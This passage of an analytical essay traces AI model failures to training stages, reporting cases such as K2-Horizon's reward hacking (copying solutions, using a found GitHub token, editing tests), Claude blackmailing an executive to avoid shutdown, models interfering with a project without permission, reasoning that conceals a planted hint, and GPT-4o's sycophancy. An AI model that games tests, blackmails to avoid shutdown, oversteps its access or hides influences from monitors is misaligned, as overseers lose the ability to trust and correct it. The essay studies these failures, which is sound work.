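The released 375-billion-parameter model passed 500 of 712 trials (89 tasks with eight attempts each). The developers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the passing trials for reward hacking. It flagged 24 of them (4.8 percent), all on 10 tasks. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent.

In eight of the flagged trials, the model read the expected answer in files used to set up the task. In five it copied a fix from the public repository of the software it was supposed to repair, and in another five it used correct results in the files it was given. In four it downloaded the benchmark's solution. In only two did it manipulate the tests, as in the test-file example.

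In one trial, the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, where programmers share code, and used the site to find the task's solution, writing "Jackpot!" in the process.

The audit covered only the released model, so it can't show when this behaviour began. *K2-Horizon* reports that the developers put a GitHub token in the practice environments during RL. By mistake, the token initially gave access to their private repositories, where agents could find solutions to the tasks. This may have taught the model to look for answers on GitHub, but the developers do not connect the token to the behaviour. The SFT demonstrations, which came mainly from two other companies' models, might also have contained similar searches.

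Repeating the audit on the earlier checkpoints would help decide between these explanations. The auditor should count hacks per attempt and include failed attempts, because a model that passes only 38 percent of its trials will probably produce fewer successful hacks even if it tries them just as often.

### Habits learned from fine-tuning data

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, and a model can learn accidental patterns from the mixture. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several of these patterns in Tülu 3. For example, the model sometimes answered formally worded requests with unrequested computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

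The researchers measured each habit by adding its apparent trigger to ordinary questions and recording how much more often the habit appeared. They repeated this after SFT, DPO and the final RL stage. The habits included very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and code with no introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function". Later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The habits generally persisted. Even after RL on mathematics problems, the model still called on a mathematics program it could not use and invented the program's output.

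Developers therefore can't rely on later training to fix problems introduced by SFT. But these checkpoints start after SFT, so a habit seen in them could have existed before it. Murray and colleagues tested this for one habit by retraining. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as do 93 percent of the relevant training examples. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

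Several choices within SFT contributed to another habit, denying true claims. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the problem, but so did adding examples that accepted true claims. Leaving out the rest of the dataset that the 250 examples came from also made the model less likely to contradict people. A checkpoint saved at the end of SFT would combine the effects of all these choices.

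### The stage at which diversity falls

Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but it is a problem for fiction or for questions on which people reasonably disagree. Yang measured it with the branching factor,

B = e^H

where H is the average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A branching factor of 3 means that the model has, in effect, three equally likely continuations at each step.

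On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42.3 percent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9 percent from SFT and 25.6 percent from DPO. The larger reduction therefore came from SFT in the smaller model and from DPO in the larger one, although both models belong to the same family and went through the same named stages. Yang suggests that which stage has the larger effect depends on model size and training details.

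Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
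| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions ended with similar diversity but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues point to the SFT data, which came from two other models for Think and from more varied sources for Instruct. DPO may have removed little diversity from Think because little remained after SFT.

However, the Instruct row is misleading as a history of that model. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 percent of its diversity. Instruct's SFT appears to have lowered diversity by 38 points when compared with the pretrained model, but it raised diversity by 24 points from the checkpoint it started from. Karouzos and colleagues mention this recovery and acknowledge that it may partly result from retraining a model whose diversity had collapsed. An investigator who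 didn't know the order of the checkpoints would blame Instruct's SFT for a loss it had partly reversed.

The same family shows why testing only the final model is not enough. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 models gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate was 35.4 percent for the pretrained model, 4.8 percent for Instruct after SFT and 9.8 percent for the final Instruct model. DPO increased the rate after SFT had lowered it. A developer who compared only the first and last models would see a large improvement and miss the safer checkpoint in between.

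### Following hints and hiding it

A model that reasons in writing may leave out what influenced its answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested this in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, using the 32-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo 3. They asked it 100 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in data attached to the prompt. They checked whether the model chose that answer and whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

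The last two columns show net following, which is how much more often the model chose the planted answer with the hint than without it.

| Checkpoint | Followed the hint | Followers who concealed it | Net following with reasoning | Net following without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11% | 78% | 4 points | 11 points |
| After SFT | 19% | 43% | 19 points | 30 points |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | 11 points | 9 points |
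| After RL | 10% | 51% | 7 points | 19 points |

Hint-following peaked after SFT, and concealment then rose during DPO. The small fall in concealment after RL was not statistically significant. Dhoot and colleagues draw no conclusions from the pretrained model's concealment rate, because it often gave the planted answer without any reasoning or rambled without mentioning the hint.

Concealment rose among followers at DPO mainly because open following fell, so the rise is less alarming than it looks. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of concealed following among all answers, which was 8 percent after SFT and 9 percent after DPO. Open following fell from about 11 to 6 percent. The transcripts also suggest some change in how the model reached the planted answer. After SFT, it often worked out the right answer, noted the conflict and wrote that it would go with the planted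 one. After DPO, it was more likely to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer.

The measured effect of RL also depended on the test. When the model could reason first, RL reduced net following from 11 to 7 points. When it had to answer immediately, net following rose from 9 to 19 points. A team that ran only the usual test, with reasoning, would have concluded that RL made the model more resistant to hints and would have missed the increase in immediate answers.

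### What the date of a behavior shows

A behaviour may appear at one stage because an earlier stage prepared the model for it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the rate of reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 3 percent after SFT and 17 percent after RL. These two figures can't establish whether RL would have had the same effect without the earlier SFT. In Jose and Stastny's experiment on consequentialist reasoning, the effect needed both the documents and RL. Someone who looked only at checkpoints from the combined run would have attributed it to RL.

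One checkpoint per stage may also be too few. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment in open models typically developed late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned at least 75 percent of the intended task. A checkpoint saved at the end would contain a misaligned model, but one saved somewhat earlier might contain a model that had learned the task without becoming misaligned. The researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o but not save it partway, so they tried training it on successive batches of examples. Small batches produced no measurable change, while large ones skipped over the transition to misalignment.

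The point at which a behaviour begins can also differ between runs. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems and found that when hacking began depended on the training setup and chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack. For example, presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. A developer who finds that hacking began at step 200 of one run should expect it to begin at a different step in the next.

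Even so, unlike a lifecycle chart, checkpoints let an investigator compare what went into a training stage with what came out, as with the bank's swapped column headings, at least for behaviors that someone knows how to test. They are most useful for detection, because they show the earliest saved model in which a given test finds the failure. They can also help with repair, since a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and train from there.

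Checkpoints are much less informative about a behaviour's origin. CRISP-DM would put them all in its modeling phase, so they divide the work more finely than its chart does. But the difference between two checkpoints reflects everything that happened between them, including the data, the reward and any access token left in the environment. An investigator needs the records that a lifecycle model requires to separate these influences, and then usually has to retrain. The K2-Horizon developers used their records to explain why their model learned to wait, but only Murray and colleagues changed the suspected data and trained again.

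## Developers' own investigations of failures

Companies that build closed models have every checkpoint, the training data, the reward code and enough computing power to train again. Outside researchers usually lack these. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how they traced three failures in their own models: a habit of mentioning goblins, blackmail in fictional tests, and excessive flattery.

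### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's mild habit of mentioning goblins from the first complaints onward. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

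The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts checked where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in other answers. The mentions would have been spread more evenly if the increase had come from an internet trend.

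The instruction explained some of the whimsy, but not why it grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same tasks during RL, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets, a figure that measures how consistent the preference was but not how strong.

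Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instruction, where this reward never applied. OpenAI tracked the rates with and without the instruction during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This is good evidence that the habit transferred, though it doesn't mean that goblins became equally common in both cases. If the rate tripled from 2 to 6 percent with the instruction and from 0.02 to 0.06 percent without it, a Nerdy answer would still be 100 times as likely to mention a goblin.

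The habit is hard to classify as outer or inner misalignment. The reward favored goblins under the Nerdy instruction, which its designers did not want, but the model also produced them without the instruction, when the reward gave them no credit.

OpenAI also describes a loop between training stages. RL made creature words more frequent in the model's answers, some of those answers became SFT data, and SFT made the words more frequent still. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

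In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to bring up creatures.

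GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from the SFT examples, from the reward, or from both. Training it with both, with only the examples, with only the reward, and with neither would help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI reports no such runs, and no results from a model trained entirely after the repairs.

Outsiders have tested part of the explanation on small models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on answers that contained the word "goblin", using a different fixed instruction for each copy. They measured how much more often a model mentioned goblins under its training instruction than under others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was 17 points in one model and 10 in the other, so the habit had spread widely to other instructions. After training with an instruction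 to act as a playful mentor, which resembles the Nerdy instruction, the gap was 62 points.

That result fits OpenAI's traffic figures, in which goblins also stayed heavily concentrated in one personality. It gives less support to the idea that a playful instruction alone would spread goblins far. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without any instruction and then taught it sycophancy under other instructions, the gap for sycophancy shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. How far a habit spreads can thus depend on an earlier stage that taught something unrelated. These models learned from demonstrations rather than a reward, so the experiment can't show what happened at OpenAI.

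### Blackmail

In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the system down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent of runs, so the cause was probably not specific to Anthropic.

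Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
- Other training, such as practice on programming tasks, had generalized badly.
- Safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story.

Claude 4's developers think the failure was largely due to a gap between its training and the test. Nearly all of its safety training used chats in which the model had no tools, but in the test it could send emails by itself. The AI's name in the scenario also mattered. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character it had learned to play.

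The retraining experiments changed one part of the process at a time. In one, the researchers trained a base model (a model before post-training) on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, then gave it the same generic fine-tuning as a baseline model. Misaligned behavior fell significantly, although the stories did not target blackmail. In another, they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to existing RL safety exercises. The tools were useless for the requests, but behavior in the tests improved somewhat faster.

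The researchers tested whether safety training had been rewarding the behavior by running RL on harmlessness exercises, starting from four versions of a smaller model. Alignment improved even in the version without special preparation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, adds that a scaled-down run of the company's post-training on alignment data lowered misalignment only slightly before the improvement stopped. These results suggest that the safety training was too weak for this situation rather than harmful.

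Kutasov and colleagues also treat the RL result as evidence against the second explanation, bad generalization from other training. I find this less convincing, because the RL run used only harmlessness exercises and could not show what large amounts of RL on programming might do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* gives a reason not to rule this explanation out.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on synthetic transcripts of tool use. The model then leaked information more often in a scenario from the same family of tests, and filtering the transcripts made little difference. However, blackmail stayed below 3 percent, and a result from Llama is only weak evidence about Claude.

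The next experiments compared ways of filling the gap. The rates below are for versions of Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training data | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the model declines a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which it also discusses its values | About 3% |
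| A larger set of these, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

In the rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Leaving out this step removed most of the benefit. A description giving only the dataset's topic and size would not have distinguished the rewritten dataset from the one without rewriting.

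In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The advantage persisted through RL on harmlessness exercises. These figures come from different models and tests than those in the table, so they aren't evidence that documents work less well than advice.

Training on scenarios that resemble the test reduced misbehavior on the test but did not improve results on a broader alignment assessment that the researchers had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has said publicly that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on such scenarios, so at least its own score is weaker evidence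 of alignment.

A perfect score also does not rule out failures that the test does not cover. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional research project that the AI had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and concealed it in 11. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates do not predict how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

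### Pretraining text or a gap in safety training

The Next Web's headline attributes the blackmail to stories about evil AI, an explanation that came from Anthropic. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which the company identified such text as the original source. Anthropic added that post-training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either, which is a brief version of the gap explanation.

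Both accounts can be true, because the failure may have needed both the expectations from pretraining and the gap in safety training. But someone who blames the stories would filter the pretraining text, while someone who blames the gap would look for other situations that safety training had missed. The stories alone also cannot explain why the same kind of training had worked well enough in chats.

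The gap resembles the missing data on new customers in the bank example. Safety data without tool use was adequate while people mostly chatted with the model, but became inadequate when they started using it as an agent. An investigator who searched that data for a harmful example might have found nothing wrong.

The specific claim about evil AI has weaker support than the general claim about pretraining. Anthropic's experiments added good stories but did not remove bad ones. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that fit the results. The model may have learned the plot from stories of people blackmailing each other, or RL may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. Many positive stories could have overwhelmed either cause.

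According to one reply to the essay, the story experiment is still useful evidence because it shows that pretraining-style text can change behavior after ordinary post-training. This seems right, but the experiment supports a plausible mechanism rather than the headlines' account of what happened. Removing the text would be a more direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out text about AI improved the finished model only slightly, though that model was much smaller.

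The repair's success is also limited to the problem it addressed. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers taught the model a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations, then trained it with RL on programming tasks where it could cheat.

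The same reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate on one benchmark from 3 to 38 percent in models without the constitution training, and models with that training also learned to hack. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, although the reasons were rather artificial because the researchers derived the rules from American interests. Filling a gap in safety training may therefore do little to counter a bad reward that comes later.

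### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed how the company used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

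Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.4 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points with one new signal and by 0.2 with two. With all three, it trails by 0.2, so training starts to favor flattery. The signals' effects simply add up, and removing any one of the three would put the frank answer back in the lead.

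OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it. The problem was what the tests measured:

- Automatic evaluations of mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers spent time with the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off.

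OpenAI discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but no release test measured it. The company weighed good quantitative results against the testers' impressions and released the model.

In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less flattering account of these events, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The discussion may never have become a formal test result, but the two accounts differ on how specific the warning was.

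OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring an earlier version of the model, from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming.

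If the March version was already sycophantic, the April changes made an existing problem worse, and restoring the previous checkpoint did not remove its original cause. The newspaper also reported a simpler cause than OpenAI's second explanation did, saying that teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users liked. Retraining the update without each change, and without several at once, could show whether that weighting alone was enough to cause the problem. OpenAI has published no such experiment, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

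### What lifecycle records would have added

The table gives the most likely answers for each investigation. "First warning" is when someone first noticed a problem.

| | Goblins | Blackmail | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Reward for the Nerdy personality; for GPT-5.5, possibly reused answers in SFT | Pretrained expectations together with a gap in safety training | Several changes in post-training, perhaps added to an earlier problem |
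| First warning | User complaints after GPT-5.1's release | Alignment assessment of the Claude 4 models | Expert testing before release |
| Possible earlier detection | Comparing rewards for similar answers during RL | Testing early checkpoints with tools | A sycophancy test of the combined model |
| Repair | Remove the reward and filter the data; prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 | Documents, better demonstrations and more varied RL | Prompt change, then an earlier version; new release tests |

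CRISP-DM would put the rewards and most of the training in its modeling phase, which is too broad to help with any of these cases. Its documents could still have been useful. A complete CRISP-ML(Q) record would probably have helped most with the blackmail, because teams following that process write down requirements based on the setting in which people will use the model. The team could have compared a requirement to act safely with tools against a description of the safety data and seen that the data included almost no tool use. That would have given them a reason to test the model with tools, though it would not have predicted blackmail.

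A record of where each training example came from would have helped OpenAI trace the goblins. Studer and colleagues recommend version control for data so that a team can trace errors and harmful changes. If OpenAI had recorded the model, instruction and reward behind every SFT example, it could have looked up which examples came from Nerdy training. Finding the cause sooner might also have kept the goblins out of GPT-5.5. But under CRISP-ML(Q), teams check data against requirements they write in advance, such as plausible values and formats, and nobody would have thought to write one limiting references to goblins.

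OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, so restating that goal would have added little. CRISP-ML(Q) also calls for measurable success criteria that don't contradict one another. A team following it should have noticed that users' approval could conflict with the Model Spec and that no test measured this conflict. Someone would still have had to decide how to respond to the testers' warning. OpenAI has since said that behavior problems can block a release even when user trials look good.

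### What outsiders can check

Companies decide which investigations to publish, and they have reasons to prefer failures that are harmless, already public or largely fixed. On April 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI's goblin report, Willison (2026) blogged a quotation of the ban on creatures in Codex's instructions. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the ban in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub. OpenAI may already have been preparing its report, but the published cases are still not a random sample, so they can't show how often developers look for a cause and fail to find one.

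Outsiders also can't repeat the decisive comparisons. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may get different results because of undocumented details. Experiments on open models can test whether a proposed mechanism is possible, as the goblin experiment did. Interviews can reveal a warning that a company left out of its own account, but even interviews with 40 employees could not establish which of GPT-4o's changes was necessary for the failure unless someone had trained the model without that change.

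## How frontier training departs from the assumed sequence of stages

Outsiders can study how a few teams train large models, though they can't repeat a company's private investigation. The K2-Horizon developers published logs, code and checkpoints for six models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, went through most of the stages that newer lifecycle models list, but in an unusual order and partly in parallel.

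### K2-Horizon from pretraining to release

*K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with an updated data mix in the second. The family's pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and some of the text already resembled the demonstrations that developers use for SFT. Before mid-training, the developers averaged the last few checkpoints, so mid-training started from a model that no single training step had produced.

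Mid-training used another 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages. The model's context window grew from 32,000 tokens in the first stage to 512,000 in the last two. The developers also added transcripts of agents using tools during mid-training, instead of saving them for post-training.

The developers then made five copies of the model and trained each by RL in one area: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions and admitting ignorance. Training the copies separately kept problems in one area from spreading to the others and let teams work on different clusters with their own settings. They then merged the five models by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes.

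SFT came last and used 330 billion tokens. Two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of the demonstrations. The developers used both successful and unsuccessful demonstrations for the first 280 billion tokens, then reused only the successful ones for the last 50 billion. RL took 4.7 days, and SFT took 8.6 days.

The simple chain of training stages has to become a branching one. If B is the mid-trained model, R₁ to R₅ are the five RL runs, G is the merge and S is SFT, the finished model is

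M = S(G(R₁(B), R₂(B), R₃(B), R₄(B), R₅(B)))

The merge changed the model's behavior too. On a test of how well a model avoids making up answers, the mid-trained model scored 15.1, the relevant specialist 20.8 and the merged model 34.9, so most of the improvement appeared only after the merge. On a banking test, by contrast, the merged model kept only 8.5 of the 13 points that the specialist had gained. A merge could presumably also create a bad behavior that tests of the five specialists would miss. The "after RL" checkpoint in the developers' study of command loops was this merged model, so the drop in exact repetition may have come from any of the RL runs or from combining them.

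The recipe differed within the family:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | RL | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375B | 15.1 trillion | Five parallel specialists, merged | SFT, 330 billion tokens |
| 36B and 32B | 22 trillion | None | SFT, 270 billion tokens |
| 7B and 3.7B | About 22 trillion | Specialists, merged; coding starts from a math-trained copy | SFT, 250 billion tokens, then brief training against repetitive loops |
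| 0.9B | 5 trillion | Math and coding in turn, twice; then two parallel specialists, merged | Distillation from several teacher models, no SFT |

If the largest model cheated on a task and the 32-billion-parameter model did not, RL would be an obvious possible cause, but the models also differ in size, architecture and amount of pretraining.

### Other routes to a finished model

Reflection's Beam, also released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, followed by two mid-training stages. Reflection then trained two specialists, one for agentic work and one for alignment, each by SFT followed by RL. It combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the specialists assigned to them.

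One version of this method, which *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) describes for the model MiMo-V2-Flash, includes a reward for each token of

ln(p_teacher / p_student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40 percent and the student gives it 10 percent, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −1.39.

A chart with one box for SFT and one for RL would make Beam and K2-Horizon look alike, although the two teams used these methods in opposite orders and combined their specialists differently. If Beam cheated on a coding task, its agentic specialist might have learned to cheat, or distillation might have weakened what its alignment specialist had learned. Testing both specialists on the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

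*Replay, Don't Resample* reports that frontier pipelines commonly train specialists and then combine them, because RL on many areas at once can cause interference between those areas. Small models can also have complicated training histories. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes post-training that started with distillation, then alternated between SFT and RL, with checkpoints averaged between some of the rounds.

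### One model for many purposes

A CRISP-DM project starts from a business need, such as keeping a bank's customers. A general model has to serve many needs, and training for one can harm another. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a team building a model for a company's mix of requests tried RL with three kinds of reward at once. The model followed instructions less strictly but improved on the other rewards, so the team trained three copies separately and merged them.

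*Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that serves more than 100,000 developers inside one large company. After further training on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), the model scored 18 points higher on a refactoring benchmark. But its results on writing new repositories from scratch improved with two of the agent programs tested and got worse with two others.

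An investigator might find no faulty data or reward in either case, because training that suited one purpose worsened performance on another. To locate the cause, the investigator needs a record of which purposes conflicted and how much training each received. CRISP-DM's statement of objectives can list several goals, but it does not cover how training should balance them.

### Rewards and environments

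Under CRISP-DM, a team records the choices behind a model as settings, and newer extensions add the training objective to that record. For K2-Horizon, each specialist had its own tasks, environment and scoring. A program checked some results, and language models judged others. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, judged many of the mathematics and science answers, so a flaw in OpenAI's training could distort the reward used to train K2-Horizon.

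Even a simple reward can depend on the data around it. For questions with an answer, the K2-Horizon developers gave 1 point for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting ignorance. For questions the model should decline, admitting ignorance earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. Suppose the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. Let a be the share that have an answer, and p the model's chance of getting such a question right. Attempting an answer earns ap on average, and declining earns 0.25a + (1 − a), so attempting pays only when

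p > 0.25 + (1 − a)/a

If 90 percent of the questions have answers, the model should try when its chance of being right is above 36 percent. If 80 percent do, the threshold rises to 50 percent. With the even split that the developers used, the model should never try a question of this sort. Either the points or the mix of questions could therefore cause a model to decline too often, and correcting either could fix it.

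Environments also have bugs. If a sandbox (the isolated computer an agent works in) crashes and the attempt scores zero, training may discourage a good action. The developers therefore dropped the whole group of attempts when one failed for technical reasons. In another case, the software that described tools to the model left out some of their fields, and the model sent "date_of_birth" to an airline tool that expected "dob". Fixing the descriptions raised a benchmark score from 74.65 to 76.98 percent in one evaluation run. This was a tool-use error, not an alignment failure, but someone looking only at the training stages would have missed its cause.

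### Tests that guide training

In the churn project, the analysts set aside some customers' data to measure the model's errors. The K2-Horizon developers used benchmark results much earlier and more often. They chose the pretraining mix by predicting how a full-sized model would score, and they used the final round of SFT to address weaknesses they had found in the merged model. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also use measured weaknesses to guide improvements, and warn that competition on public leaderboards can steer training toward benchmark gains.

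Using a test's results to guide training is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the test less able to detect failures, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. Developers would need to record which tests influenced which stage, and keep at least one test that influenced no stage.

### Models that learn from other models

The bank could check its swapped column headings against the original database, but a demonstration invented by another model has no original to check against. K2-Horizon's developers did not control the training of the models that produced most of its SFT data, and some models have even more mixed origins. *ACLArena* (2026) describes Rio 3.5 Open, from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, as a merge of two other developers' models, with further distillation from a stronger teacher. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on filtered answers from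 several specialist checkpoints, then ran a light round of RL on safety, style and unnecessary refusals.

A habit traced to the SFT demonstrations may have originated in an earlier model that generated them. Reading the demonstrations may not reveal the habit, since Liu and colleagues found that political leanings could pass between models through answers to mathematics problems. The goblin references in OpenAI's models returned in a similar way, through answers that the company reused for training. A lifecycle model that begins with data collection and ends with deployment therefore has to connect to the lifecycles of earlier AI models.

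### Models at work inside the company

CRISP-DM places deployment after evaluation, but an AI company can use a new model on its own systems before releasing it. The model may therefore do consequential work before the release tests are finished, and some of that work may go into building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

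In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of Claude's role in all its AI research and development, not only coding, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures are reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

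Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. These grades are weaker evidence than an outside measurement because Claude models did much of the work and also assessed it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR thought AI assistance explained much of the change. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most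 informative.

If an AI agent writes a program to filter training data and a mistake lets through examples of cheating, CRISP-DM would correctly place the mistake in data preparation. But the same agent may have written the filters for three other datasets and repeated the mistake in each. Four engineers who each wrote one filter would be less likely to all make the same mistake. An investigator would therefore want to know which model wrote each program, what instructions it had and who reviewed the result.

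Anthropic already monitors such agents. According to IT之家, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent. Another flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. Anyone tracing a fault later would need to be able to search the rest.

### Records for tracing a failure

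The records below would help an investigator trace a failure through a branching history. An ablation run leaves out or changes one ingredient to measure the difference it makes.

| Record | Question it helps answer | Published cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instruction, reward and filter behind each training example | Did the habit come from another model? | No figure |
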